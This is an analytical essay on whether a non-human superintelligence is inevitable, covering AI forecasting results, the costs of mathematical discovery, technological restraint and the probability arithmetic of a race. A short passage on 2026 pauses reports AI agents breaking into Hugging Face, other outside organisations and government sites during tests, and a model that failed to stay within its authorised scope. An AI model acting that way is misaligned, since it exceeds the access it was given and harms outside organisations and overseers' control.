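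In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The institute warned that it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had extrapolated from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also objected in *Not So Fast* that on some questions the systems receive the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events, and that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 entrants had done worse than the market price and that none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it.

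On 5 September, an AI system won for the first time the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The questions ranged from the price of oil to whether governments would restrict data centres, and entrants scored more the closer their predictions were and the longer they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

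This doesn't amount to the meaningful superiority that Narayanan and Kapoor ruled out. In the spring Cup, people had taken the first two places, and a contest of about fifty questions involves a lot of luck. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* stresses that even the Metaculus Pros are not its Superforecasters, and says that no leading AI laboratory has accepted the company's invitation to a proper contest. The Cup's questions also resolved within four months, while governments and companies often need to look years ahead.

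In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten made a rough estimate of how far AI could surpass humans at forecasting. On a scale where an average person scores about 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100, he guessed that the best possible AI might score between 56 and 85, by analogy with past improvements in forecasting and chess. If skilled human bettors gave an event a 50% chance and it then happened, such an AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. That is far from perfect foresight, though it could be worth a fortune to an investor.

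Alexander was answering Daniel Reeves, who found in 2010 that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on football games and film revenues. Alexander objects that sports leagues deliberately match teams evenly, which makes the results unusually hard to predict. The best forecasters on Metaculus have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as people could on the sports questions. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that people are near the ceiling in forecasting, but that forecasting is the exception and AI will become far better than people at most other things.

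More information can reduce the lowest error a forecaster can achieve. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, says that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But more reading cannot make weather forecasts useful beyond about 15 days, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

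On some kinds of question, nobody has shown that machines match good forecasters. For example, customers often want to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse at such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, and that researchers are building a better test. Machines and people also share a blind spot about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, the best forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year.

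### Mathematics

Mathematics has no irreducible error of this kind, because a proof is either correct or not, and AI progress in it has not paused near the human level. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, can take specialists weeks. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

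The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it replaced Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43. Faulty problems may have lowered the earlier score, since a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key has an error, but the corrections can't plausibly account for most of the rise.

FrontierMath can't show how far a machine has surpassed people, because mathematicians wrote the problems and already knew the answers. Unsolved problems don't have this limitation. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence so far that mathematical ability can go beyond the human level.

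## What a non-human mind would cost

A mind far cleverer than ours could be possible and useful, and still cost more than its work was worth. This objection has two nearly opposite versions. Kelly thinks nobody will be able to afford human-like machines. But current training methods suggest that machines unlike us would be the expensive ones, because they would have to learn without human writing.

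### Kelly's comparison with having a baby

Kelly argues on The Technium that having a baby would be cheaper than growing artificial brain tissue, since we can make a human in nine months. But parents and teachers then spend about twenty years turning that newborn into a skilled worker. A human-like machine might need as much teaching, but if it were software, the developer would pay for that only once. If development cost $10 billion and the company ran ten million copies, each copy's share would be $1,000, far less than the cost of raising a child. Living tissue lacks this advantage because every new piece would have to grow and learn for itself. Kelly's comparison is therefore convincing for laboratory-grown brains but weak for programs, unless he is right that programs can't imitate a brain at a useful speed.

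The brain has a large energy advantage over AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre, and the institute's September 2026 ranking puts its power at about 946 megawatts, as much as 47 million brains use at 20 watts each. But electricity is a small part of the cost of machine thinking. Carlsmith estimates that one H100 chip, which draws 700 watts, does roughly as much calculation as a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 7 cents an hour. The chip itself adds about 70 cents an hour, at a price of $30,000 and a life of five years. Nobody knows how to run a human-like mind on one such chip, but if somebody did, the mind would cost less per hour than almost any worker in a rich country.

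Even where Kelly's claim is right, it doesn't weaken the niche-filling argument, because a machine that did what no person can do would not have to compete with babies, or with the billions of people who could substitute for a human-like machine. If Kelly is also right that any large mind in silicon will be unlike ours, developers would get a non-human mind at no extra cost.

### Human writing as a subsidy

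Kelly's argument doesn't show that minds unlike ours would be cheap to build. Language models learn from human writing, which records problems that other people have already paid to solve. A textbook chapter on bridges, for example, contains lessons from bridges that collapsed, and a developer can use it at almost no cost.

For a rough estimate of this subsidy, suppose a model trains on ten trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion words. At a thousand words an hour, people would need 7.5 billion hours to write them, which would cost $150 billion at $20 an hour. This covers only the writing, and the experiments, accidents and arguments behind it cost far more.

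A machine that learns without this record has to learn by trial and error. Computers can play chess quickly, so AlphaZero could play about 44 million games against itself. If each trial were a $100 laboratory test, 44 million of them would cost $4.4 billion, and running 10,000 a day would take twelve years. A better learner would need far fewer trials, but nobody knows how many. A simulator would make each trial cheaper, but engineers would need real measurements to build it, and those cost money too.

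An example from mathematics suggests how much extra work it takes to do without the human record. In 2026 an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about points in the plane, with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a later version in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, took 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem that the original could cite. Nobody had yet written that theorem in Lean, so the new version had to prove it from first principles.

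Training on human writing saves less money in the niche itself, where that writing contains no answers. Developers have to pay for trials there, whatever the machine learned from first. The cheapest plan is therefore to train a machine on what people already know and pay for trials only beyond that. Most leading developers already work roughly this way. A mind thoroughly unlike ours would be expensive by comparison, but one that is only partly unlike ours may cost little more than the systems companies are already building.

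Paying for trials also has a commercial advantage. Every developer can read much the same text, so rivals can soon match a product based on it. A company can keep the results of its own experiments secret, and so earn a larger share of what customers would pay.

### Spending and prices

Developers already spend so much that even a $4.4 billion programme of experiments looks affordable. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Most of this money is for data centres and chips that can run any kind of model.

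Estimates of what customers pay for the results disagree widely, partly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate covers | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a fixed test score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | Falls 5 to 10 times |
| Running the best model on the same tests (Gundlach and colleagues) | Same | Rises 3 to 18 times |
| Reaching a fixed level of performance by the cheapest route (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | Falls about 13 times |
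| A token, adjusted for the model's quality (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | Falls about 40% |
| A completed task, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | Up to July 2026 | Unclear |

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Price of Progress* how the price of a given score can fall while the best scores become more expensive. If the price of computing falls tenfold, but gaining one more percentage point takes a hundred times as much computing, the best result costs ten times as much as before. On one test of graduate-level science questions, they associate about half of the measured progress with higher spending.

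Epoch AI's figure comes from its September 2026 article, whose headline claim was that AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an earlier example of such savings, which came from using fewer tokens. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December a newer model needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

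Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, is more cautious. Zhu followed the list prices of models of every quality, not only the cheapest at each level, and found that the average price barely moved. The improvement came from new models that were better than the old ones at similar prices. Half of the fall in price at a given quality happened in two months, and there was no fall from January to July 2026. In November Zhu also withdrew an earlier result about the price per completed task, because its token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 that Zhu had applied to every earlier month. The data could not show whether the price per task had risen or fallen.

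At first, the price of the best models matters most to the niche-filling argument, because work that nobody has ever done will usually need them. These models are getting more expensive, so early customers would have to value the work highly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured the length of the longest tasks that AI systems could complete at least half the time for no more than a fixed fraction of what a person would cost. With limits from a quarter down to a thirty-second of the human cost, progress was about as fast as with no limit. This offers some reassurance about affordability, but the comparison covers only tasks that people can do, since other tasks have no human cost to compare with.

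### The price of answers that nobody had

Epoch AI has since put a price on solving some mathematical problems that no person had solved. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, was famous for posing problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists more than 1,200 of them, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a person who solved any one of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

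Epoch gave five AI models one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. The models had to submit a proof or disproof that passed an automatic check in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Astra's 68 attempts had a total budget of $20,400, so each solution cost at most about $10,200 when failed attempts are included.

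That figure follows the official rules, but the actual spending was higher. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's meter used an older, cheaper model's prices, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. With the extra money, Astra solved a third problem, which Epoch left out of the official score. The run cost about $37,000 for three solutions, or a little over $12,000 each.

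Epoch then tried again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five of the problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per problem solved. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $4,600, about 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest went on failures, including 172 attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Most of the cost here came from not knowing in advance which five problems Astra could solve. With that knowledge, solving them might have cost about $1,600 each.

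Even $44,000 per problem is cheap compared with human work. Suppose a mathematician costs a university $100,000 a year in salary and overheads. To match Astra's cost, the mathematician would have to solve one of these problems about every five months, or every five weeks if the right figure is $10,200. No one has come close to that rate on problems like these. Erdős posed problem 1 in 1931, when he was 18. It asks how many whole numbers one can choose up to a given limit if no two groups of them may have the same sum. Mathematicians worked on it for decades, and Astra's cheapest disproof of his conjecture cost $405.

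The value of the answers is harder to estimate. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 is modest for an important open problem, and a university might agree. A company looking for profit probably wouldn't, because nobody can patent a theorem. Erdős offered cash prizes for some of his problems, but one of his largest, $5,000, was less than half of $10,200. The only supplier also soon had competition. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

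These costs also depend on existing human work. Astra learned from human writing, and Epoch gave it an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A machine without either might have found different solutions, but it would first have had to rediscover a great deal of mathematics.

Checking was also almost free. Suppose a chemical company asks a machine 68 questions about new materials and gets two right answers, each worth $1 million. Computing would cost only $20,400, but a laboratory has no equivalent of Lean, so the company would have to test all 68 suggestions to find the two that work. At $50,000 a test, it would spend $3.4 million on testing to gain $2 million. It would break even at about $29,000 a test. This problem would be worst with a strange mind that made many suggestions, because nobody could rule out the bad ones by following its reasoning.

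### Whether cost delays or prevents

A shortage of money is the most immediate threat. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth in core businesses* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day at the end of October, after disappointing results. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion for the quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier. They are borrowing to cover the gap. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and Bank of America forecasts that spending on data centres could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

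In August, before the shares fell, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. If it does become one, projects to build machines without existing customers will probably lose their funding first. But the $1.1 billion that Ineffable Intelligence raised to build a mind without human data is about 0.15% of what the four large companies plan to spend this year, so a much poorer industry could still support such a project. Investment in AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. A slump could delay a non-human mind by many years, but would prevent one only if it were permanent.

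Chips and power are already scarce. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries of capacity from other companies rather than a lack of money. Scarce chips go to whoever earns the most from them now, which favours familiar products over experiments. The shortage may last for years, but supply is growing. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. Power can't be a permanent barrier to general minds as such, because the human brain is a general mind and uses very little power. A non-human mind might need much more power, but nothing suggests that it must.

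Falling prices seem to guarantee that developers will eventually fill the niche. For a solution that costs $44,000 now, the estimates above imply very different prices later.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $26,400 | $9,500 |
| 5 times | $8,800 | $350 |
| 13 times | $3,400 | $20 |

Zhu warns against forecasting from the 40% rate, and the other declines could also slow. These rates apply to computing but not to experiments, since cells don't grow faster when chips get cheaper. Still, if the price of computing keeps falling steadily, any fixed amount of it will eventually become affordable.

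Cheaper computing also improves the substitutes. In the earlier example, an unlike mind whose work was worth $10 billion was worth building for $1 billion, because the best substitute gave customers only $4 billion in value. Now suppose the cost falls to $100 million, but the same progress improves human-like machines and narrow tools until they give customers $9.8 billion in value. With the same one-in-four chance of success, the expected gain is only $50 million, which is less than the project would cost. Cost could therefore keep the niche empty permanently, but only if the substitutes came to do nearly everything the unlike mind could do.

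## What "inevitable" would require

High costs could delay a non-human superintelligence, and good substitutes could make one pointless. Someone who accepts the niche-filling argument can reply that some developer will eventually build one anyway. People use "inevitable" for at least four different claims of this kind.

| Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Developers can build it | Physics rules it out, or no workable method exists |
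| Somebody will build it if research continues | Research continues indefinitely and nobody ever builds it |
| Somebody will build it whatever anyone decides | People could realistically make, and keep to, a decision that prevents it |
| Somebody will build it soon | It takes longer than the stated period |

According to the niche-filling argument, somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone decides. Whether that is true has little to do with how soon it might happen. A film due in cinemas next month will probably come out, but the studio could still cancel it, whereas nothing we do will stop the Sun from becoming a red giant in about five billion years. Rapid progress in AI is therefore evidence that superintelligence may come soon, but much weaker evidence that nobody could stop it.

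### Whether people eventually build everything possible

Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity*. He conjectured that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding affects which capabilities arrive first, but he thinks it doesn't affect which ones eventually arrive. A neglected capability may come by an indirect route, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. For example, reading the first human genome took 13 years and cost about $3 billion, but a laboratory can now read one for a few hundred dollars.

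Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A possible technology might be too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued. He adds that someone could find the general idea plausible without thinking it strictly true, and could then look for exceptions. Exceptions matter for the niche-filling argument because it is about a single technology. Even if people eventually build 99% of what is possible, a non-human superintelligence might be in the other 1%.

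The conjecture is also about capabilities, and most capabilities can come from more than one technology. Human-like machines, narrow tools or better-organised scientists might cure a disease or prove a theorem, and the conjecture would then be true without any non-human superintelligence. It supports the argument directly only if having such a mind is itself a basic capability, or if nothing else could do some of its work. The second condition is the same as the value premise. A civilisation might also obtain a capability and not use it. Several countries could build nuclear weapons but choose not to, and a civilisation might likewise learn how to make a non-human superintelligence and never make one.

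Research could also stop. Bostrom's paper considers human extinction, repeated collapses of civilisation and a lasting plateau among the possible futures. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that somebody builds the superintelligence and a 0.5% chance that research ends for good. The superintelligence then has about a 91% chance of coming first, which makes it very likely but not inevitable, because a large enough war could prevent it.

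### Why a ban might only help a rival

Vinge wrote that if superhuman intelligence "can happen, it will", even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and he thought these advantages were too compelling for laws or customs to stop people from pursuing them. He allowed that superhuman machines might never arrive for technical reasons. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 could have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and hardware might stop improving long before it closed the gap.

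A ban fails in the way Vinge describes only if somebody outside it has the means to go ahead and expects to gain enough from doing so. Historians have long argued about a more general form of his claim, technological determinism, which holds that technology follows its own course and societies have to adapt. Critics reply that people choose at every step which machines to fund, buy and forbid. Both sides can be right. Choices matter a great deal within one country over ten years, but over centuries and among many rivals, states that refuse a powerful technology tend to lose wars or markets to states that adopt it, so most of the survivors are adopters. This competition between people makes technology look autonomous.

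Japan's restraint in developing guns lasted while no strong rival was nearby. During more than two centuries of internal peace and very limited contact with foreigners, its rulers kept gun-making under tight control and had little need for better guns. In 1853 American warships arrived to force the country to open its ports, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

The pressure on developers should be weaker in an empty niche than in an occupied one. A company that refuses to build a better programming assistant loses customers to a company that builds one, while a company that refuses to build a mind for work that nobody does gives up a possible profit but keeps its existing customers. Competition would force it to build such a mind only if the mind also helped rivals in fields where they already compete, for example by designing better chips or weapons. This is quite possible,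 but Vinge's argument still applies best to machines that do what people already do.

### The arithmetic of "someone will"

It is tempting to think that with so many developers and so much time, somebody is bound to succeed. If *N* developers each have a probability *q* of succeeding, and their results are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If 20 developers each have an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 88%, although each developer will probably fail. By the same calculation, a 5% chance of success every year gives a 92% chance of success within 50 years.

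The yearly chance might change, however. The table shows the probability of success by various dates if the chance starts at 5% and then changes in different ways.

| Yearly chance | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 92% | 99.4% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 20, then 1 in 21, then 1 in 22, and so on | 72% | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| Halves every ten years | 63% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

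In the middle row, the probability that nobody has succeeded is 19/20 × 20/21 × 21/22 and so on. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 19/(19 + *T*) after *T* years, which falls towards zero. In the last row, the first ten yearly chances add up to 0.5, the next ten to 0.25, and all of them together to 1. Success becomes certain in the long run only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit, which can happen even if the chances fade, as long as they don't fade too quickly.

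The chances of success could fall if substitutes improved until few customers wanted anything else, if researchers used up the promising methods, or if opposition led to legal restrictions. They could also rise, since cheaper computing lets more people try. Nobody can measure these chances for a machine that nobody has built, so we can't use the arithmetic to determine whether success is certain. But it does show that unlimited time alone doesn't guarantee success.

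Whether the developers' chances are independent matters just as much. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods can produce such a mind. If they can, each of the 20 developers has a 20% chance of success, and if they can't, each has none. Each developer's overall chance is still 10%, but the probability that at least one succeeds falls from 88% to about 49%. Adding a thousand more developers could not raise it above 50%. Leading AI companies depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips and use similar designs and training text. A company such as Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to do without human data, can add more to the total probability than another company using the same methods as the rest, even if its own chance is smaller.

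Shared suppliers and laws also give governments a way to intervene. If a ban stopped 15 of the 20 independent developers, the probability that at least one developer succeeds would fall from 88% to 41%. Vinge is right that somebody else might then build a superintelligence first, but people could still affect the outcome.

### Technologies that people have held back

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone at the United States patent office on 14 February 1876. Kelly used many such cases in his 2010 book *What Technology Wants* to argue that technologies would arrive in much the same order if history ran again. He thinks technology in general is inevitable but doubts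 that anyone will build a superhuman AI.

These coincidences are good evidence that the inventions didn't depend on any one person. If Bell had become a farmer, we would still have telephones. But hardly anybody wanted to prevent the telephone, so the list is little evidence about inventions that many people oppose. It also leaves out inventions that nobody made, so it can't show what share of possible inventions people eventually make.

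The research organisation AI Impacts has collected evidence on the other side. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three cases that Jeffrey Heninger investigated. The first is geoengineering, here meaning releasing particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. It might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research. The second is vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. These might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one took place only after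 regulators had approved several vaccines. The third is nuclear power, which Italy banned and which safety rules made about ten times as expensive to build in the United States.

The sums are enormous, but Korzekwa says it isn't clear who could have collected them, which is his main reason for doubting that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Nobody gets paid for cooling the planet, and the drug companies might have sold about as many doses if the vaccines had arrived a month earlier. In the condition for building, these technologies had a very large *V* and possibly a tiny *k*. They may have stalled because they weren't profitable, with ethics making them easier to turn down.

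AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* adds a longer list of plausible cases that the organisation hasn't investigated, such as genetic engineering of humans and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in most refrigerators that damaged the ozone layer. The table includes both, along with human cloning and mirror life, which are more recent examples of restraint.

| Technology | Strong commercial demand? | What happened |
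|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | No obvious customer | Very little research until 2006, and no large-scale use |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Uncertain | Rare, but researchers still run them |
| Nuclear power | Yes, but coal and gas also supply electricity | Some countries stopped and others continued |
| CFCs | Yes, until manufacturers had replacements | Nearly all production ended under a 1987 treaty |
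| Editing the genes of human embryos | Some | One scientist announced births in 2018 |
| Cloning people | Little | No verified case |
| Mirror life | None yet | Nobody can make it yet |

Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. But few people want to clone a baby, since parents have other ways to have children. Companies do clone where there are customers and no ban. Several will copy a dead pet, and one charges about $50,000 for a dog.

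Mirror life would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness to ours. For example, all known living things build their proteins from left-handed building blocks, and a mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a bacterium, so it could spread unchecked. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. At meetings since then, scientists have agreed more easily that nobody should make a mirror cell than on which earlier steps to restrict. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make small ones without a living mirror cell. So this is a promising case of scientists stopping early, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a lot of money is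 at stake.

CFCs are a better test, because companies were already selling them in huge quantities. Governments agreed to phase them out, and eventually every country joined the treaty. When somebody in eastern China began making one of them again, scientists detected the new emissions in the atmosphere, and they fell after the discovery became public. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that people never give up a profitable technology. But manufacturers had found replacements for CFCs, whereas an unfilled niche is by definition work that nothing else can do.

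The gene-editing case supports Vinge's argument. Nearly all scientists opposed using edited embryos to make babies, but in 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had done it, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. If the goal is that nobody ever does something, a norm that 99.9% of people respect may not be enough. Korzekwa makes a related point by comparing AI with nuclear power. Two nuclear plants carry roughly twice the risk of one, so restraint in half the world still helps a lot, but a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

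A gene editor needs much less equipment than the developer of a leading AI model, though, so outsiders are more likely to notice the AI developer. Korzekwa expects the lessons of nuclear power to transfer better to AI if powerful systems require large facilities and equipment that governments can track. But he notes that a data centre training an AI system can be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI than on nuclear power, because a company can train and start selling an AI system within a year and may break even a few years later.

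Restraint also tends to weaken or spread suddenly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years. Conversely, Korzekwa notes that limits on nuclear power slowed the learning that would have made later plants cheaper. He is very uncertain whether limits on the sale of AI would have the same effect, because developers might be able to make dangerous systems while selling few of them. None of the three technologies Heninger studied disappeared. The evidence suggests that people can delay and restrict a profitable technology for decades, but stopping everyone for good usually takes either weak demand or a good replacement.

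### Whether the prediction makes itself true

Some critics think that calling AI "inevitable" mainly expresses a view about history, or is a tactic for getting what one wants. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide people who expect AI to transform society into those who think it is certain, such as Vinge, and those who think it is likely, such as Bostrom. They argue that the first group relies on assumptions that science can't prove, including that intelligence doesn't have to be biological and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Such forecasts have a poor record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics who fit curves to history have done badly too. Theodore Modis, who expects growth to level off, forecast that internet use would settle at around 72% of the population, but it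 has reached about 92% in the United States.

The niche-filling argument can avoid part of this criticism because it sets no date. Slow progress would be enough, as long as research continues and the yearly chance of success doesn't fall too fast. But the argument must still show that superintelligence is certain. Fisher and Severini accept that one could defend the weaker claim that transformation is likely, and nearly all the evidence for the niche-filling argument supports a claim of that sort.

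They also argue that belief in inevitability helps to make it true. Companies and governments that expect a superintelligence will race to have it first, and if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, puts this more strongly in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He writes that people have "manufactured" inevitability through choices about funding, attention and legitimacy, and that other choices would lead to other futures. Investors put in money because general AI seems close, researchers join the companies that have the money, and governments put off regulation so as not to handicap their own firms. He thinks that executives who call progress unstoppable mean that they themselves can't be stopped.

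The best reply is that a prediction can serve someone's interests and still be correct, as when a drug company truthfully says that its drug works. A self-fulfilling prediction can also be correct. If investors, researchers and governments will predictably keep making the choices that O'Sullivan describes, his account explains why superintelligence is coming. He agrees that further technological change is inevitable and objects only to the claim that its direction is.

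But the reply supports only the claim that somebody will build a superintelligence. It makes the outcome depend on what people decide, which is incompatible with the niche-filling argument. It also weakens the case that the superintelligence would be non-human. O'Sullivan says that money for scaling up language models leaves other approaches short of funds and researchers, so a self-fulfilling prophecy of superintelligence might produce a very capable machine that learned from our writing and thinks much as we do.

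### The pauses of 2026

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, which applies Vinge's reasoning, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

Then incidents involving their own AI systems gave the companies reasons to stop. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, reported in *Improving our alignment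 and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Further incidents led to the September pause that OpenAI complained about in its November essay. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI also dropped the October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

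On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own.

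So developers can stop, sometimes despite competition. But each company stopped by itself, usually after something had gone wrong. A pause also has little effect on the long-run probability if the yearly chance of success is the same afterwards. With a steady 5% chance a year, stopping every developer for one year lowers the 50-year probability only from 92.3% to 91.9%.

Governments could do more, because they can stop several companies at once. The American government, which has authority over most of the leading ones, has refused to do so. President Donald Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside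 auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, and its terms deal more with how companies check their work than with how fast they develop AI. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. These talks could one day lead to shared limits, but the two countries have not yet agreed to any.

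It is as hard to show that people will never build something as to show that they certainly will, because the same arithmetic applies to a permanent ban as to a permanent race. If every country agreed to a ban, and it had only a 2% chance of collapsing in any year, it would have about a 13% chance of lasting a century. To keep the niche empty forever, the yearly chance of collapse would have to fall toward zero, perhaps because each generation grew up taking the ban for granted, or because nobody had much reason to want the machine any more.

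Expert forecasts also fall short of certainty. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of a panel of AI experts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050. These answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and another 40% in the 50 years after that. In both periods, that is a little over a 2% chance in each year that it hasn't already arrived. Combining medians this way is rough, and the panel didn't forecast anything after 2100, but its answers don't suggest that the annual chance declines this century.

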